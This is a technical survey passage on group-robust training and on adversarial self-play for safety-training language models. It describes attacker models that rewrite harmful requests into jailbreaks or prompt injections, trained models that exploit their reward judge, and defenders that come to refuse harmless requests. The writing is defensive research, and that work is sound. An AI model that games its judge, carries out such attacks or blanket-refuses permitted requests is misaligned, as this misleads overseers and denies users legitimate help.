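Sagawa and colleagues also tried to correct for the larger train-test gap in small groups. They added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land, but would add only 0.06 for a group of 1,000 images. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA,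 it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. If C is too large, the adjustment helps the small groups but harms the large ones.

Once a network can't fit everything, fixed weights become a serious competitor. Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often and tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method:

| Dataset | Ordinary: worst group | Equal sampling: worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
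|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds may come partly from the group adjustment. Without it, group DRO's earlier results were 84.6% and 86.0%, below the 88.0% for equal sampling. On MultiNLI, equal sampling overemphasized a rare group and did worse than ordinary training.

Fixed weights can also fail in principle when the loss is nonconvex. Suppose a model has three possible settings, and its losses on two groups are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). The second has the lowest worst-case loss. But for any fixed weights, the first or third setting has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted loss never selects the second. For convex losses on suitable sets, the solution with the lowest worst-case loss also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed weights,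 though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem.

### Losses with polynomial tails

Another remedy changes the loss so that weights keep their effect even when the model fits everything. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin m grows. Ke Alexander Wang and co-workers proposed a loss that falls like m^(−α) instead, and a weight then rescales the margin rather than shifting it:

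$$q\,m^{-\alpha} = \left(q^{-1/\alpha}\,m\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

A shift becomes negligible as the margins grow, but a rescaling doesn't. In the example with 95 points at −1 and 5 at 1, the unweighted boundary converges to about 0.45 when α = 1. Giving the two classes equal total weight moves the limit to 0, and giving the minority 95% of the weight moves it to −0.45. The proof covers linear classifiers with fixed weights, and Zhai and colleagues extend it to weights that converge to positive values. This remedy needs group labels to set the weights, and it doesn't specify which weights to use.

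Under an exponential loss, adding a constant to the network's scores for a small group during training is equivalent to reweighting that group, so it affects the course of training but not the final direction. Dividing the scores by a group-specific constant does change the final direction and can give small groups a larger margin.

### Balanced subsets and the last layer

Unlike reweighting, discarding examples from the large groups changes which examples determine the boundary. In the example where each class spreads over a distance of 1, keeping only 5 of the 95 majority examples lowers the minority's expected error from about 8% to 4% and raises the majority's from almost nothing to 4%. Byrd and Lipton found the same contrast with images of cats and dogs. Removing images of one class changed the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

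Cutting every group to the size of the smallest would discard most of the training data. This would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, with 56 in each of the four groups, and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

Retraining only the last layer avoids some of this drawback. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) first trains the network on all the data in the usual way, then refits the final linear layer on a smaller set with groups of equal size. Only this smaller set needs group labels. DFR helps if the network has already learned the useful features but relies too much on the misleading ones. Balancing the smaller set is essential because the last layer of a 50-layer residual network has 2,048 inputs and could fit 224 examples perfectly under any weighting.

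Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared these methods on two sets of clinical notes and one of hate speech. Each dataset combined text from two sources. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in testing this ratio was reversed. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the three datasets:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Use of source labels |
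|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% | model selection |
| Group DRO | 57% | training and model selection |
| Just Train Twice | 58% | model selection |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 60% | retraining and model selection |
| Repeating examples from small groups | 64% | training and model selection |
| Discarding examples from large groups | 65% | training and model selection |

Just Train Twice trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong, so training doesn't require group labels. Tan and colleagues still used group labels to select models for all the methods, choosing settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

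Group DRO brought no gain here, while simple balancing raised accuracy by seven to eight points. Most of that gain came from the two harder datasets. On one of them, accuracy rose from 37% to 47% with either kind of balancing. Smaller differences in the table are uncertain, since results on single datasets often varied by 2 to 5 points between random seeds, and group DRO varied by 9 on one dataset. Repeating examples adds no new information about where a group lies, so its benefit should eventually fade, as it does with weighting. Repetition may have helped here because choosing the best checkpoint amounts to early stopping.

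### Language models that can't fit all their data

A language model in pretraining usually sees most of its text only once or a few times, and nobody can predict the next word with certainty, so its losses stay well above zero. Improving on one kind of text can then come at the expense of another, so group weights still influence training.

DoReMi, which Xie and co-workers introduced in 2023, uses group DRO to choose the mix of training text. The groups are sources, such as websites, books and code. DoReMi first trains a small reference model. A second small model then trains with group DRO, but the adversary sets the group weights according to how far this model's loss exceeds the reference model's on each source. The group weights, averaged over this run, set the proportions of the sources used to train a large model in the usual way.

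DoReMi compares the second model's loss with a reference model's because some text is inherently harder to predict. Suppose the second model has a loss of 3.0 on one source and 1.5 on another, while the reference model has 2.9 and 1.1. Plain group DRO would give more weight to the first source because its loss is higher, but DoReMi would give more weight to the second, where the gap to the reference is 0.4 rather than 0.1 and the model has more room to improve.

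Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, changed how the adversary updates its weights. Their method penalizes weights that stray far from equal, and the learner uses weights extrapolated from the adversary's last two moves:

$$\bar q_t = q_t + c_t\,(q_t - q_{t-1}),$$

where c_t depends on the step sizes. This resembles an optimistic step, but it requires storing only one extra number per group instead of a second copy of the network. An extrapolated weight can even be negative, in which case the learner briefly moves to raise that group's loss. The convergence proof covers a single neuron with squared loss, and guarantees an error within a constant factor of the best possible one.

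Cao and colleagues also tried the update on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, continuing its pretraining for up to 92 million tokens. The baseline, which they label DoReMi, was a related method that adjusts the mixture during training without a separate small model. Average accuracy over 11 tasks was 49.87% with the new update and 48.91% with the baseline. About two-thirds of this gain came from BoolQ, a yes-or-no question-answering task, and without it the gain would be 0.34 points. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't test whether performance on the worst source of text improved.

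In preference training, a model may or may not be able to fit every group's data. Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and co-workers proposed in 2024, gives more weight to groups of people whose preferences the model satisfies least. If two groups prefer opposite answers to the same prompt, and the prompt doesn't identify the group, no model can fit both, so the weights determine the compromise. But if the groups rate different prompts, a large model may fit every recorded preference, and the weights should lose their effect, as they do on CelebA. The same should apply to reinforcement learning on groups of tasks. Reweighting can direct training toward the tasks a model still fails, but once the model solves every training task, the weights can't improve its performance on new ones.

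## Training language models against learned attackers

Chat models should refuse harmful requests however the user words them. Developers often collect successful attacks, train the model on them and then collect new ones, so training lags behind new attacks. Several recent methods instead train an attacker alongside the chat model, which is called the defender. The attacker is a language model that rewrites requests to get harmful answers from the defender. In the terms used so far, the defender is the learner and the attacker is the adversary.

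A judge, usually a third language model, gives answer b to prompt a a reward r(a, b) between −1 and 1, with negative values for harmful answers. In the zero-sum version, the loss is

$$f(x,y) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_y,\; b\sim\pi_x(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,b)\big],$$

where the attacker with weights y samples prompts from π_y and the defender with weights x samples answers from π_x.

Attacks on images follow the gradient of the loss back to the pixels. Text has no such gradient, because words can't change by small amounts and sampling a word isn't a differentiable step. Both players therefore use reinforcement learning, which samples text and makes well-rewarded text more likely. The attacker's gradient is

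$$\nabla_y f = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(a,b)\,\nabla_y \log \pi_y(a)\big].$$

The attacker can estimate its policy gradient from the judge's scores alone, without the defender's gradients. But the estimate is noisy, and if every sampled attack fails, those that nearly worked may get the same reward as those that had no chance.

The loss is linear in each player's probabilities, so the nonconvexity comes from the networks' weights, as in the hidden bilinear games. Unlike a player of rock-paper-scissors, however, the defender sees its opponent's move before it responds. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use this to show that the idealized game has a unique Nash equilibrium. With a KL penalty of strength β toward a reference model π_ref, the defender's best policy is

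$$\pi^*(b\mid a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid a)\, e^{r(a,b)/\beta}.$$

This policy doesn't depend on the attacker. A defender with separate parameters for every prompt could learn the best answers once and never have to unlearn them. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training against a new attack can undo its defense against an old one, which makes cycling possible.

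### Perturbing embeddings or activations

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector, its embedding, and then computes further vectors, its activations, layer by layer. These are continuous, so an attack can change them by gradient ascent, as PGD changes pixels:

$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x,\,h+\delta)\Big].$$

Here h is the embeddings or activations, and L is the loss for failing to give a safe answer. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) cites Xhonneux and co-workers, who perturb embeddings because searching over text takes a lot of compute.

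The perturbed vectors need not correspond to any text, so the defender may train against attacks that no user could carry out, which could make it too cautious. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared LLM-LAT, which perturbs activations, with their own method, Self-RedTeam, which trains on text. LLM-LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models also answered fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest that look harmful. The share answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. With Self-RedTeam, the two models answered 94.8% and 96.4%, respectively.

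This is a single comparison by the developers of a competing method. Smaller perturbations or more harmless training examples might give a better balance.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, and the defender answers the rewritten version. Each role reasons privately before it writes. A classifier judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns rewards for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite rewards. Both also earn rewards for correct formatting, and the attacker earns one for keeping the original request's intent, so the full game isn't exactly zero-sum.

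Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem for the zero-sum version. Suppose a refusal always gets a reward of 0, a safe answer gets at least 0 and a harmful one gets −1. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's average reward is at least 0, because otherwise the defender could do better by refusing everything. The attacker can't lower this average by switching to another prompt, so the defender's average reward on every prompt is at least 0. If the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, that answer must be safe.

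The theorem applies only at an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to reach exactly. "Safe" means safe according to the judge. A defender that samples its answers satisfies the bound only on average. If the attacker never uses a prompt at equilibrium and a helpful answer to it earns 1, the defender could answer it harmfully up to half the time.

La Malfa and colleagues show that an equilibrium can also include a defender that refuses everything. If the attacker sends only prompts to which no answer earns a positive reward, the defender can't do better than refuse, and the attacker can't push the reward below 0. A perfect defender that also helps with every harmless request gets the same reward against this attacker. Self-RedTeam counters this by making half of its requests harmless.

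Using one model for both roles also makes the updates harder to balance. Suppose the defender wins three of four exchanges, so its rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1 and the attacker's are −1, −1, −1 and 1. The average over both roles is 0. If training subtracted this average from every reward, each failed attack would count −1 and the successful one +1, so the attacker's update would mostly discourage the attacks it had just written. Self-RedTeam instead subtracts each role's average reward and divides by that role's standard deviation, so each failed attack counts −0.58 and the successful one +1.73.

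Liu and colleagues call this normalization critical for learning from opposite rewards. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) had reported a related problem in a word game, where negative values of this kind could destabilize training and damage the model's general language ability.

### Separate models and rewards that don't cancel

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither answers the request nor properly declines it. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless one only if the defender declines to help. Gibberish is then a poor outcome for both players. The rewards no longer add up to zero, so convergence results for zero-sum games don't automatically apply.

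AdvGame also uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. A shared model may also refuse to attack. The safety-trained Llama model refused to write any attacks, so they had to use a version without its safety training as the attacker.

Both AdvGame models learn from pairs of outputs that the judge compares, instead of from individual scores. A moving average of each model's weights writes the training text. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5 7B on three benchmarks:

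| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker trained only on format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker to succeed helped, but less than pairwise judging or the moving average did. Training uses the moving average, as in Lookahead for GANs, so each player learns from text that changes more slowly than text from the current weights would.

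La Malfa and colleagues attribute weak attackers to the attacker and defender sharing weights. When the defender resists an attack, the same update makes the defender's answer more likely and the attack less likely, and the two changes can interfere. Part of their argument also applies without shared weights, because a better defender lowers the attacker's reward in any zero-sum game. But with shared weights, updating the defender also changes how the model writes attacks.

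Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), an alternative to Self-RedTeam, freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional weights for each role. Against the original 3B and 7B Qwen models, ABS attackers succeeded on 35% and 24% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. The stronger attackers didn't always produce stronger defenders. At 14B, attacks succeeded less often against Self-RedTeam's defender on four of five tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights between the roles, because Self-RedTeam trains all the model's weights and ABS trains only 1% to 3% as many. ABS training occasionally collapsed, after which the model produced nonsense such as a string of exclamation marks.

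WaltzRL removes the opposition between the players. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train one model to answer users and another to give it feedback. The answering model earns a reward if its answer is neither harmful nor an unnecessary refusal, and the feedback model earns one if its advice improves the answer. With both models used together after training, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and unnecessary refusals on another benchmark fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Because the models don't compete, the usual cause of rotation is absent, but there is also no trained attacker searching for new weaknesses.

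### Cycling and convergence

In Self-RedTeam's training curves, the defender starts weak and gradually improves while attacks succeed less often. This is consistent with progress toward an equilibrium but doesn't establish it, because attack success would also fall if the attacker got worse.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained separate attacker and defender models in alternating phases of ten steps, freezing one while the other learned. They had already trained the attacker against a fixed model. Both models' rewards fluctuated, then settled after about 500 steps.

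They then tested parts of the method with three random seeds each. Shortening the phases to one step barely changed the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, which went from 21.8% (standard deviation 5.4 points) to 22.9% (6.6 points). Without the attacker's earlier training, the rate was 32.1% (16.9 points). These runs lasted only 300 steps, so they may not show where training would have settled.

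Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that an untrained attacker lets the defender dominate, because blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The algorithm they use, GRPO, makes this worse. It samples several outputs for the same request and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attack fails equally, all the rewards match the average and the attacker's update is zero. Training can then stall for much the same reason as in a GAN whose discriminator is too good.

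Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable, with large fluctuations and low rewards for the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues later called their runs stable, but mainly because the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, which is a different measure. They also changed several other parts of the method, so the disagreement may not come from GRPO itself.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, is a much larger attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it with about as much computation as they used for the reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models. It specializes in prompt injection, in which untrusted text, such as part of a web page or an email, is designed to divert a model from its task. The attacker trains by self-play against many defenders, which train at the same time, and it can query a defender repeatedly before submitting an attack.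 Training rewards the attacker for a valid, successful attack and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

Wallace and colleagues describe self-play training as "healthy and stable". Their evidence comes from smaller controlled runs, in which the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to block a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily. Robustness also rose faster and ended higher than in training against frozen attackers, even those that could query the defender and revise their attacks.

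Dips and recoveries alone can't rule out cycling, because the attacker might be returning to strategies that the defender has forgotten how to block. Wallace and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders saved at different times, and later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, a later attacker would do worse than earlier ones against some earlier defenders. This is the most direct evidence against cycling in any of these studies, although it comes from one type of task and from the model's developer. It shows continued improvement but doesn't establish that training converged to an equilibrium.

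Reusing stored examples might also help prevent cycling by keeping the defender from forgetting old attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang et al.) combines self-play with experience replay, which reuses earlier experience in training.

### Loss of diversity

An attacker's reward usually depends on whether an attack succeeds, not on whether it is new, so the attacker can settle on a single strategy. This resembles mode collapse in a GAN.

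When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, even though its starting requests were varied. The share of its rewrites that kept the original intent of the request also fell to about 60%. A frozen defender never learns to resist a tactic that works, so training puts little pressure on the attacker to find another. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

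Training the defender at the same time doesn't always prevent this collapse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker also narrowed to a few approaches while its defender kept learning. The researchers tried two remedies that keep word choice more random, though an attacker can vary its wording and still repeat the same idea. One remedy increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged.

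GPT-Red's developers also found that self-play with a single defender often led to a narrow set of attacks. Using many defenders with different weaknesses pushed the attacker to adapt to each one. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others. Multiple defenders therefore look more promising than randomness in the wording, though none of these studies compares the two directly.

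### Blanket refusal

A defender that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so the attack success rate against it is zero. Most methods therefore mix in harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them. GPT-Red's defenders must also complete their original task, so they are penalized for refusing.

These safeguards work unevenly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before AdvGame training and 69.9% after it, while Qwen2.5 7B still answered 94.4% after AdvGame training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Llama answered 93.6% of such prompts after self-play with private reasoning and 52.8% after self-play without it.

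A stronger attacker can also make the defender refuse more harmless prompts. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7B attacker with a 14B one, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of harmless prompts that the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

### Exploiting the judge

Reinforcement learning maximizes the judge's score even where that score is wrong, and AdvGame's results suggest how misleading the score can be. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing pairs, both players' validation rewards looked better, but the trained defender gave harmful answers about three times as often on HarmBench. The rewards came from different judges, so the higher ones weren't evidence that the models were better.

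Simple rules can block some of these exploits. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if it switched to a non-Latin script when answering an English request, since this could fool the judge. They also gave the attacker zero reward if it answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), by Tan, Yu and colleagues, makes the evaluator a third role in the training game.

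Liu and colleagues offer evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains aren't specific to its judge. Attack success also fell under other judges and on benchmarks with predefined labels. This makes it less likely that the gains come from exploiting one judge's quirks, but different judges can make the same mistakes.

The measured rates still depend heavily on the test. On WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 49% for Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen2.5 7B, while Paulus and colleagues report 41% and La Malfa and colleagues report 73%. The original model's rate also varies, between 70% and 90%. Such numbers are most useful for comparing models within one study.

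### Attack success and exploitability

The attack success rate during training measures only the current attacker's success, so it can fall even as the defender becomes easier for a new attacker to exploit. For example, suppose ten strategies work against a defender and the attacker has come to use only one of them. Once the defender blocks that strategy, the measured success rate is zero, but a new attacker could still succeed with any of the other nine.

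Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen defenders with AdvGame's own attacker and three outside methods. PAIR and TAP revise readable prompts, while GCG uses the defender's gradients and can produce unreadable text. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Defender | AdvGame's attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
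| AdvGame | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's attacker succeeded against its defender 11.3% of the time, but GCG succeeded 25.3%. The ranking of the defenders also depends on the attack. AdvGame is far ahead of Self-RedTeam on readable attacks but slightly behind on GCG. This isn't surprising, since AdvGame trains only against readable text, but it means that a defender's success against its training attacker is weak evidence of how it will do against other kinds of attack.

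Self-RedTeam's defenders also remained vulnerable to an outside attack that plans over several turns of conversation. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 62% for the 3B Qwen model, from 88% to 80% for the 7B model and from 76% to 66% for the 14B model. Nobody had trained this attack against these defenders, so an attacker trained against them might do better.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and ran its own tests of the resulting model. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise each attack, but it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests on attacks, datasets and types of task held out from training. It also resisted all the competition's human-written attacks, after a correction for one grading error.

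These tests are harder than replaying the training attacks, but they don't measure exploitability either. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so it had not adapted to GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train new attackers against it, preferably outside OpenAI and from several starting models, until their success rates stopped rising. Even that would give only a lower bound on exploitability.
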